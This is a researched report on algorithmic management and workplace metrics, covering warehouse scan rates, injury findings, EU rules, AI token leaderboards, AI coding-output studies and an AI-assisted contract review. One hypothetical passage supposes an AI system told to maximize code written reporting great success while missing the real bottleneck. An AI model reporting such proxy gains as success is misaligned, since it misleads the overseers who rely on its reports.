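Gap's workers did not design the new schedules they had to work. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a study for the OECD, Milanez (2025) tested whether workers and managers at three German manufacturing firms could agree on the design of an algorithmic management system before their firm introduced it. Workers tried a simulated system in a laboratory experiment, and the researchers could alter the system to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers and managers then discussed its design with representatives from the works council, the elected body that speaks for employees in a German firm.

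They agreed on a design that would improve the workers' jobs and that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains. The productivity result was therefore the participants' prediction. It may have been a good one, since they knew the work, but they had also just negotiated a compromise, and people who have done that tend to think well of it. The executives in Mathewson's study had also been confident, and they were often wrong.

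The study is reasonable evidence that such talks can produce a design both sides accept, at least in firms that already have works councils. That has some value, given how much trouble timing men without their agreement caused at Watertown. The study provides hardly any evidence that the agreed design would produce as much as the original. To test that, a firm would have to run each version in different departments for a year or so and compare output, defects and how many people quit. Milanez also calls for studies with more participants, industries and countries.

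### Where the results conflict

The consultants near Mumbai raised productivity by measuring more, while Bernstein raised it by limiting what managers could see. These results conflict largely because the factories started with different amounts of measurement. Many of the textile plants did not systematically record defects or stock, so almost any reliable measure gave managers something to act on. The phone factory already counted nearly everything, and its managers still had the output figures with the curtain in place.

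Counting results probably works best where the count captures most of what makes the work good, as it did for trousers. On the jacket line, the trackers measured only results and efficiency still fell, which is a reason for caution about advising managers to measure results closely and leave workers some privacy about methods.

The evidence conflicts less on what gets workers to share their knowledge. The cutters in Sialkot and the operators in China knew things that would have helped the firm, but they stood to lose by telling managers. A month's pay was enough to change this in Sialkot, as was a curtain in China. The promise of job security at NUMMI may have done the same for the teams who timed their own work. If workers still stand to lose by sharing their methods, a system that collects those methods will probably record the official version rather than what workers actually do.

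All these experiments measure quick effects more reliably than slow ones. Suppose a redesign immediately raises output by 5 per cent, but the firm then loses skill at a rate that lowers output by 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten months, about the length of the Gap trial, output is still almost 4 per cent higher than before, and the redesign looks like a success. The gain disappears after three years and four months. After nine years, the point at which Bloom and colleagues went back to Mumbai, output would be 8.5 per cent lower than if the firm had changed nothing.

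A trial can also end before the ratchet effect appears. The phone factory's customers often negotiated prices that assumed it would become more efficient. If managers had responded to the curtained lines by raising everyone's target to 240 units an hour, the operators would have learned that revealing good methods brought more work, and they might have gone back to hiding them. A short trial can just as easily miss slow gains, such as the value of keeping experienced shop assistants for several more years.

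Employers can also limit what researchers learn, because most trials need their permission and a firm that expects bad results can refuse. Researchers can sometimes get around this by recruiting workers through a union. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* reports a randomized experiment with food-delivery riders whose orders an algorithm assigns, recruited through one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions. Losses that build up slowly are harder to study without the employer's help, because only the employer can keep a comparison group going for years. It has little reason to do so if the early results are good, and once it extends the redesign to every branch, there are no unchanged branches left to compare.

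## Surveys, injury records and investigations of algorithmic management

Few firms have run a controlled trial of the software they use to manage people. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from surveys of managers and workers, injury records and government investigations. These sources cover far more workplaces than the experiments in Sialkot or at Gap, but they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect.

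### How many firms use it

The OECD's survey covered 6,047 firms. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that between June and August 2024 the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers about workplaces of 20 or more people. In the United States, 90 per cent of the managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

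These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. The OECD listed 15 uses, from setting schedules to watching for fatigue, and one was enough for a firm to count. It also counted software that only collects data about workers. A firm that fills its rota by computer is therefore an adopter, and so is one that scores phone calls and disciplines people automatically. American and European firms differ much more in what they use the software for:

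| Use of software, as managers reported it | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Performance leaderboards | about 50% | 7% |

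According to Stan, the OECD attributes the gap between American and European firms to differences in regulation. That is plausible, since European law restricts what employers may do with personal data and often gives works councils a say, but the survey did not test it. American firms reported more of nearly everything. The OECD found that 76 per cent of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five. Some American managers may simply have said yes to every question.

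Firms without such tools most often cited cost as the reason. Staff resistance was the second most common reason in every country except the United States. Resistance can therefore stop a firm from buying the software, and a study of firms that already use it would miss this.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a short opinion poll, of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies. It found that 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026). The question combined the two, so a shop with a customer chatbot would count. Among the users, 36 per cent monitored performance or productivity with it (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026), which is about 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed. Nine in ten companies said people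 made the decisions, and almost half did not trust such systems with decisions about staff.

Workers report less algorithmic management than managers do. The Commission's research centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025, and about a quarter were managed this way, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. This is compatible with the managers' higher figure, because a firm counts as a user even if the software manages only a few of its staff. Workers may also be unaware of the software. *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), from the EU agency Eurofound, explains that the agency's own survey asked people how far a computer program carried out each management task. They could report only the programs they had noticed.

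### Better decisions for managers, more strain for workers

In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved. They reported having more information, deciding faster and having more freedom to decide. Many also reported being more satisfied with their own jobs. But nearly two-thirds had at least one worry. It was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, according to 28 per cent, and 27 per cent said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

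The workers' surveys are less favourable. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict. In the United States, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety and more pressure to work faster than they felt was safe. They also reported more injuries in the past year, especially ones that needed medical attention or time off.

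These results don't necessarily contradict the managers'. Seeing everyone's speed gives managers more freedom to act on it, but may reduce the workers' own freedom. The harm seems to vary between workplaces. A Norwegian survey, summarized by the centre-left European think tank FEPS, linked algorithmic management to lower autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, but found that working conditions made a large difference.

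Managers and workers may also mean different things by consultation, since a firm can easily count an announcement as consultation. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers about the tools. In a Finnish survey that FEPS also summarizes, only a minority were happy with how their employer communicated or believed they had a say in how it used algorithms. The two surveys cover different countries.

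None of these surveys measured output or the quality of the work, so they can suggest a hidden cost but can't show whether the firm gained more than its workers lost.

### What the scanner records at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case of software that sets a pace and checks whether people keep to it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how workers experience this system. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people employed at 16 warehouses in 12 American states.

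Workers scan their badges when they start. Every item, shelf and container has a barcode, and the software times the gap between scans to calculate a "rate", the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour. According to posts in the online communities, new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, had to exceed 200 items an hour (one every 18 seconds), and the standard reached 420 (one every 8.6 seconds) in peak season.

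When a worker has not scanned anything for a few minutes, the system records "time off task", and a manager may ask for an explanation. One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant immediate dismissal. Another said that managers who did not accept a worker's excuse treated even 99.6 per cent of the required rate as underperformance.

Scans record picking and packing well but almost all other work poorly. People who restock stations, clear empty containers or teach newcomers produce few scans. One worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand, because otherwise she appeared to be doing nothing. The system also counted tasks missed while a conveyor was broken against the worker, and it made too little allowance for large or hard-to-process items.

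Managers could correct these errors, but they did not have to. One worker, whose hour of work had been recorded as a break, said she was lucky to be on good terms with her managers. Another described managers editing time records to hide hours that would have made their own throughput look bad. Like the group chief at Hawthorne, these managers had their own reasons for reporting a tidier account than the true one.

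### Pace, injuries and Amazon's reply

Sixteen interviews cannot show whether the pace of work injures people. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported on an 18-month investigation. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies.

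Amazon's injury rate exceeds the rate at other companies by more than it exceeds the industry average, because Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that their injuries raise that average. Suppose a hypothetical firm employs 40 per cent of an industry's workers, and they are injured twice as often as workers at other firms. The industry average is then 1.4 times the rate at the other firms, and the large firm's rate is only 43 per cent above that average.

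The committee also obtained internal Amazon research. The Project Soteria team linked the pace of work to injuries and recommended easing discipline for slow work. The Project Elderwand team estimated that pickers at robotic workstations could repeat their movements up to 1,940 times in a ten-hour shift before their risk of injury rose. If each item picked is one repetition, that limit is 194 items an hour, slightly below the standard workers described for new pickers. According to the committee's staff, Amazon did not adopt the teams' main recommendations, partly out of concern for customer service.

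Taylor had no instrument to measure tiredness, but Amazon had an estimate of where the harm began. If the committee's account is right, ignorance was not the main obstacle to a safer pace, so better analysis, by a human or an AI, would not have been enough to achieve one.

Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It also said that a second team had reviewed Project Soteria's analysis and found it flawed, and that Amazon's recorded injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019. Both sides' injury figures can be correct, since Amazon's rate could have fallen that much and still be higher than other firms'. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute over Soteria without the underlying data.

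Regulators and judges have not resolved the matter either. Washington state had cited Amazon for a hazardous pace of work, but in 2024 a judge at the state's industrial appeals board threw out the citations, a ruling Amazon pointed to in its reply. That year California fined the company $5.9 million for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed. In December it settled federal ergonomics cases covering ten sites, paying $145,000 and agreeing to measures across the company. The California case was about disclosure, and the federal settlement does not establish what caused the injuries.

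The best independent evidence on warehouse robots is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), in which Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones. Severe injuries were about 40 per cent less common in the robotic warehouses, but less severe injuries were about 77 per cent more common. Robots that bring shelves to the picker remove much of the walking and some of the heavy work, but they also let the picker repeat the same few movements much faster.

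A manager could therefore call the robots a success or a failure depending on which injuries the company counted. Suppose a conventional warehouse has three severe and three lesser injuries per hundred workers. With the changes that Burtch and his colleagues found, a robotic one would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 lesser injuries. The total would rise from 6 to 7.1, although most people would probably prefer the second mix. A company can also reduce the number of injuries that lead to missed workdays by giving injured people light duties. That may be good for them, but it makes missed workdays a less reliable measure of harm.

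*The New York Times* reported in 2021 that before the pandemic Amazon had been losing about 150 per cent of its hourly workforce each year. That was less than half of Ford's rate in 1913, but it meant replacing the average worker every eight months. An internal memo from 2021 warned that the company could run out of people to hire in the United States by 2024. High turnover can become costly even for a firm that trains new workers cheaply, but the cost comes years after the savings and is not reflected in workers' hourly rates.

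### Tricks that raise the rate

Amazon workers described "tricks" for coping with the system, most of which raised their recorded rate. A picker whose next items were far apart could log out for five minutes, let the system give the route to someone else, and log back in for a better one. A stower with ten copies of a book could scan the same copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten books away at once.

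A third worker printed the barcodes for items and their locations and scanned them from one spot instead of walking to each shelf. She said that pickers who followed the computer's instructions had to keep making the same trips back and forth. Other tricks gave workers a little rest. Pickers found that time on a menu screen did not count as idle, so they opened the menu before going to the bathroom. Neighbours scanned an item for each other so that neither would be recorded as off task.

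These tricks have different effects on Amazon. Dropping a slow route raises one person's rate by passing the problem to a colleague. Scanning ten books together may save time, but a miscount leaves the stock records wrong. One interviewee called mismatches between the records and the shelves the company's biggest issue. The printed barcodes may partly reflect a better way of organizing the job, like the shortcuts that operators in Bernstein's phone factory hid from their managers. The rate rises in all three cases, so nobody can tell a better method from a worse one by the rate alone.

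Roy's machinists had mostly gamed the system by holding output down. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees worried instead about falling below a minimum, and described no agreed ceiling. The difference probably comes from how the firms paid and disciplined workers. Roy's colleagues could earn more by speeding up, until the firm cut the price per piece. A warehouse worker on hourly pay has little to gain from a high rate but could lose the job over a low one, so making that rate look better is more useful than agreeing on a limit. Cheon and Erickson also expect that workers kept some tricks to themselves, so the study may have missed some output restriction.

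Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using Burawoy's idea of a game that keeps people working. They doubt that the company would try hard to stop the tricks, since most of them helped it get the high rates it wanted. The idea of a game reasonably explains the tricks that save effort. It fits less well with someone racing to recover the rate lost during a 15-minute break, which sounds more like fear of falling below the minimum rate than play.

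### Whether to call it digital Taylorism

Stark and Vanden Broeck (2024), in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, think "digital Taylorism", the name many writers give such systems, is misleading because it treats algorithmic management as a new way to supervise labour. They contrast Taylor's typical organization, the factory, which has an inside and an outside, with the platform, where many of the people who create value are not employees. With one click, someone who buys a product through a social network may trigger an order to a supplier, give data to advertisers and recommend the product to friends.

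They also argue that platforms control people differently from Taylor. Under Taylor, instructions went down a chain of command. On eBay, buyers rate sellers without being their bosses, and eBay uses the ratings to rank sellers while denying responsibility for the ratings. Taylor standardized workers' motions, whereas recommendation systems keep sorting people into new groups based on their behaviour. Platforms also promise to give users what they want immediately, while Taylor promised efficiency.

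This is a strong argument about eBay, but it hardly applies to warehouses. Stark and Vanden Broeck classify Amazon's distribution centres as scientific management and apply the new category only to its online platforms. Taylor would have recognized the methods used in the warehouse: the scanner times short elements of work, someone other than the worker plans the route, and a manager deals with anyone who falls behind.

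Taylor would have objected to other parts of Amazon's system. He offered workers extra pay for meeting the task, while the workers Cheon interviewed described a minimum they could be disciplined for missing. He also wanted measurement to replace the foreman's arbitrary power, but Amazon's managers decided whose idle time to excuse. Stark and Vanden Broeck's point about responsibility applies beyond platforms, since unclear accountability was the most common worry among the managers the OECD surveyed, most of whom presumably worked in ordinary firms.

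*Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, argues that treating the software as digital Taylorism leads regulators to attack optimization itself, when the problem is what the software optimizes and who chooses those goals. Most systems optimize for speed, throughput and cost because these are easy to measure. A scheduling program could also account for minimum rest, preferred hours or the tasks a worker would like to learn, and existing mathematical methods can balance several goals at once.

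The Gap trial supports this, since steadier shifts were good for sales. So does NUMMI, where workers accepted very detailed standards that they had written themselves. Amazon's case supports the point about who chooses. The hard part of setting a limit of 1,940 repetitions a shift is getting someone with authority to accept it, since programming it would be easy.

But by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a system that optimizes rest and preferred hours as well as output may still sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. The jacket makers in Ranganathan and Benson's study also pose a difficulty for CEPS, because counting apparently lowered their efficiency even without any optimization.

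### What European law requires

The EU's most specific rules on algorithmic management are in the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the directive creates a rebuttable presumption of employment, so a platform that disputes a worker's status must prove that the worker is not an employee. Workers also gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

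Two days before the deadline, some member states had still not adopted the necessary laws, and Human Rights Watch, in *EU* (2026), called on them to do so urgently.

The directive does not help ordinary employees in warehouses or call centres, who have to rely mainly on general labour law, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. Aloisi and De Stefano describe the gaps in this protection. An employer can process personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. The AI Act classes some employment systems as high-risk and sets oversight and transparency rules for them, but it applies only to AI, so a program that simply divides items scanned by hours worked may fall outside it.

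The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act to fill some of these gaps. At the end of November 2026 it had not adopted a proposal, but Roxana Mînzatu, the vice-president responsible, hoped it would do so in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments before and during use, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and collective bargaining over their design. They cite the OECD's consultation study in Germany as evidence that this preserves productivity, although the productivity gains in that study were predicted by its participants.

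A right to human review of decisions helps a worker whom the system wrongly recorded as idle, but it doesn't change a target rate that the system calculates correctly and that is still too high for workers' backs. Risk assessments and bargaining could address the target, if employers had to act on the results.

### Who is missing from the answers

Surveys of current staff leave out people who quit because they could not stand the job. Suppose a warehouse hires 100 people, 40 get hurt, and 30 of those 40 quit. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that 10 had been hurt, or 14 per cent instead of 40. Online communities may have the opposite bias, because people with complaints have more reason to post. Many workers also refused to talk to Cheon, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon.

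Managers who chose a system or use it regularly may sincerely believe it improves their decisions, but the OECD did not check those decisions against any outcome.

The link between monitoring and injury could also run in more than one direction. Firms with dangerous, hurried work may be more likely to install monitoring, and workers who are already exhausted may notice monitoring more. The Washington Center's differences persisted after statistical adjustment, but adjustment accounts only for measured factors. Injury logs avoid the influence of a survey respondent's mood, but they miss injuries that workers don't report or companies don't record, and they leave out ordinary exhaustion.

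Comparing Amazon with other companies has the same weakness, because their warehouses differ in size, machinery and turnover as well as pace. A better test would randomly assign similar warehouses to a higher or lower required rate and follow all their workers, including those who quit, for a year or more. Amazon already collects the scans and injury records needed for this test.

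## Case reports from organizations rebuilt around AI

Amazon counts scans in its warehouses. By early 2026, several technology companies, including Amazon, were also measuring how much their office staff used AI. They usually counted tokens, the pieces of text, each about four characters long, that AI models read and write. People chose these measures, so the results show how staff respond to a target but reveal little about which targets an AI system would pick.

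### Ranking staff by tokens

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use on their own initiative and called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times as many, and that use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

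Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, according to Meta engineers, people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and anyone who opened their prompts could see this. One engineer linked some outages to carelessly generated code. Nobody had ordered staff to raise their rankings, but Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

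The board closed two days after the technology news site The Information wrote about it. According to the closing notice, the reason was the leak of the board's data. Meta said the employee had taken the board down without being asked. Gergely suspects the company had noticed the waste.

A fairly new Microsoft engineer who was worried about job security told Gergely about inflating their token use to avoid seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features nobody would ship, and gave it tasks that were quicker to do by hand. Like the warehouse workers Cheon interviewed, the engineer was trying to stay above a minimum rather than win a prize.

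Salesforce showed its engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, recently $170 a month across two tools, and let them look up their colleagues' spending. Many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone aims for 5 per cent above last month's average, the average rises by 80 per cent in a year without anyone having more work to do. The standard can rise this way because nobody wants to be below it, whereas Roy's machinists kept their output down because they expected a harder standard.

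### Amazon's leaderboard and its new guidance

Amazon scored employees on their use of AI tools, including its coding assistant, Kiro, and awarded badges through a leaderboard called KiroRank. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes staff using an in-house agent tool to run unnecessary tasks. Amazon had also set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway.

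Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) quotes an employee who began gaming the leaderboard after hearing in a performance review that they did not use AI enough. The employee automated prompts unrelated to their job and called this "the most fun I've had at work". Burawoy's machine operators also made a game of their quota, but their game required them to produce parts.

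Amazon had closed the board by early June 2026. It told staff that the board had achieved its aim of encouraging adoption, and told reporters that the board was an unapproved test version built by employees. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. These explanations are compatible, since a board can spread the use of a tool and then become expensive. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

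In October the company published new guidance for its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo in which senior engineers call token counts, lines of code and similar measures "deeply flawed". They would rather judge people by long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. They say an engineer whose work does not benefit from AI should document why, and they call this "a finding, not a failing".

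The engineers kept the measures because they had found that AI use correlated well with results. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, explains that they want managers to ask the lightest users, around the 10th percentile, why AI is not helping them, and to check whether the heaviest users, around the 90th, are delivering correspondingly more. Checking the heaviest users' delivery is a sensible precaution, much like Taylor's inspections of the steel balls. The correlation is a weaker reason to rely on the measures. Some of it presumably arose because people who found AI useful chose to use it a lot, and it could fade once people use AI a lot to be seen using it. The memo also gives engineers a reason to use AI for show, because it tells them that it is appropriate to consider these measures when thinking about their careers.

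By the time of the memo, Amazon had also adopted a measure it calls normalised deployments, which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, as long as someone checks that the code is useful.

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had fewer problems with its own leaderboard. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company had renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When an employee's spending suddenly jumps, Shopify cuts off their access until they confirm that it was deliberate. Thawar also talks to the biggest spenders about what they are building. These checks catch wasted tokens but not every problem caused by heavy use. Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026 Shopify's chief executive complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues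 must spend time reviewing.

### AI activity in Meta's layoffs

In May 2026 Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, they would lose their jobs. Twenty-six current and former employees sued on 13 July. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their allegation that Meta used AI systems, keystroke records and token-use dashboards to score and rank people for dismissal. They argue that this penalized people who had been on medical or family leave. Meta denies wrongdoing and, according to NDTV, says humans made the decisions.

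The alleged error is easy to make. Someone who uses 100 million tokens a month but takes three months' leave in a six-month period will have half the total of a colleague who works at the same rate and takes no leave. Dividing by months worked would correct this, but only if someone thinks to do it. It also wouldn't help a person who came back from leave to find that everyone else had learned a new tool.

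The courts have not established whether any of this happened. Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order to stop the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that he found "serious questions" about the merits but no proof of irreparable injury. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that by 24 August Orrick also thought a longer-lasting injunction unlikely and the claims better suited to private arbitration. Arbitration is usually confidential, so outsiders may never learn how Meta drew up the list. Carrier Management (2026) describes the case as apparently the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

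### Doubling the number of code changes

Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, are closer to a measure of output than token counts, which measure input. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records the company shared on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

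The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself changed little, since output rose mainly after each developer began using AI, by about 12 per cent at first and then further as they used it more. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after, and accounted for the general trend by looking at developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached by April 2026. However, developers chose when to start, and other reasonable statistical methods gave much smaller average effects, so it is less certain how much AI raised output than that it did.

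He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though such a simple public target gave people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. These results are good evidence against gaming, but they do not show how much the added code was worth.

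The problem appeared in code review, where a second engineer reads a change before it goes into the product. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On those figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

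This may be harmless if the automated reviewers are good. But review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, and a company that skips it could lose that knowledge even if its reversal rate stays the same. The company judged its success by the number of completed pull requests, which reflected the faster writing but not the change in who read the code.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12 per cent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Setting every team the same target would therefore demand much more of the people who maintain old code. The company gave its developers unlimited AI use and wanted the change to work, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

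### From code written to software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, seem at first to have reached a gloomier conclusion. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The effect shrank at nearly every step between typing code and publishing a program:

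| What they counted | Level after adopting the AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

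The two studies agree where they overlap. He and colleagues found that pull requests roughly doubled, and Demirer and colleagues found a rise of about the same size at that stage. He and colleagues did not count releases or customers' use, so the company's gain may well have shrunk after the pull-request stage, as it did in the other study. Demirer and colleagues would expect the company's crowded review queue to be one of the places where this happened.

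The gain shrinks even if everyone is honest. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the release takes 7.3 days, and the team can produce 36 per cent more releases. If the writing took no time, the gain would still be only 67 per cent. An AI system told to maximize code written would report a great success in the first case and keep speeding up the writing, even though that could save at most another 1.3 days per release.

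The studies suggest different explanations for why the gain grew over time. In He and colleagues' data, it rose with each developer's accumulated use, though they could not separate this from the arrival of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed a group who had all adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The group's gain shrank at first and levelled off, then rose sharply when a stronger model came out, which suggests that better models caused the growth. If so, pushing staff to use more tokens early on would have helped less than waiting for the next model.

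### Cutting staff and taking them back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, saying calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had not considered everything relevant, and let the staff keep their jobs.

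Managers based these cuts partly on a figure about the software. The figure may have been correct, because a system can take 2,000 calls a week while other calls increase by more. The people answering the phones knew that the queue was growing, and their union could make the bank listen. If they had not had a union, the bank might have discovered its mistake more slowly, from customers.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a larger change and later reversed part of it. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied as before. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. But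 it kept the assistant, and that November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna is therefore a poor example of AI failing, though people often cite it as one. It may better show how an average can hide a loss. If the assistant handles many simple questions quickly and a few difficult ones badly, the average satisfaction score can stay level while the customers with the worst problems leave. All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public for much of this time.

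### An AI review of Veterans Affairs contracts

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI program to help choose which contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. The investigative news organization ProPublica obtained the program and published an analysis of it that June.

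Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the program in his first days at the department. It gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the department could do without it. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also estimated that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

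ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia conceded that the program had made mistakes and said nobody should simply do what it recommended. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before deciding. People therefore made the final decisions, but the AI's shortlist would matter a great deal if the reviewers were in a hurry.

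A contract's first pages often do not explain who depends on the work, and the people who know may never have written it down. Scott described this problem in formal plans, and a model that read every page would still miss the unwritten knowledge. An auditor could measure the model's errors by taking a random sample of contracts and asking the staff who use them what would happen if the contracts ended. The sample would need to include contracts the model had not flagged, because checking only the cancelled ones would miss wasteful contracts that it had passed.

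### Recording work to train AI

Taylor's observers wrote down what workers did so that managers could teach it to others. Some companies now collect records of work for AI. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs to compare its agents' work with that of people. This resembles the step in time study where the observer finds good workers and uses their performance as the standard.

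One long-serving engineer at Meta told Gergely that the token leaderboard had an unstated purpose, which was to produce more records of how engineers work with AI that Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is a suspicion that Meta has not confirmed. If it is correct, the leaderboard also made those records less useful, because some people ran pointless tasks to raise their rank. Taylor had a similar problem with workers who slowed down when they saw the stopwatch.

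Recording is much cheaper than time study and, like record-playback, can capture habits that people could not describe. But it captures only what passes through the computer, which is nearly all of a support agent's chat work but a smaller part of an engineer's job. A keystroke log would show that an engineer deleted a line, but not that a colleague had warned her over lunch that it would break the billing system.

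Workers also have more to lose from this than from a stopwatch. The plaintiffs in the Meta case allege that the systems used to rank them included "second-brain" agents that employees had trained. Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims* describes the "second brain" as a tool for sharing knowledge. Staff who believe the allegation would be wise to share less, whether or not it is true. As with the football cutters in Sialkot, a company that wants honest records of how people do their jobs may have to offer something in return, such as a share of the gains or a promise of other work.

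### Which cases become public

Outsiders learned about Claudeonomics through a leak and about KiroRank from employees who talked to reporters. People do not leak a dashboard they glance at and ignore, or sue over a reorganization that leaves everyone slightly better or slightly worse off.

Boasts have the same problem in reverse. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That may be true, but it is weak evidence about his other engineers. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so he has a financial interest in their use.

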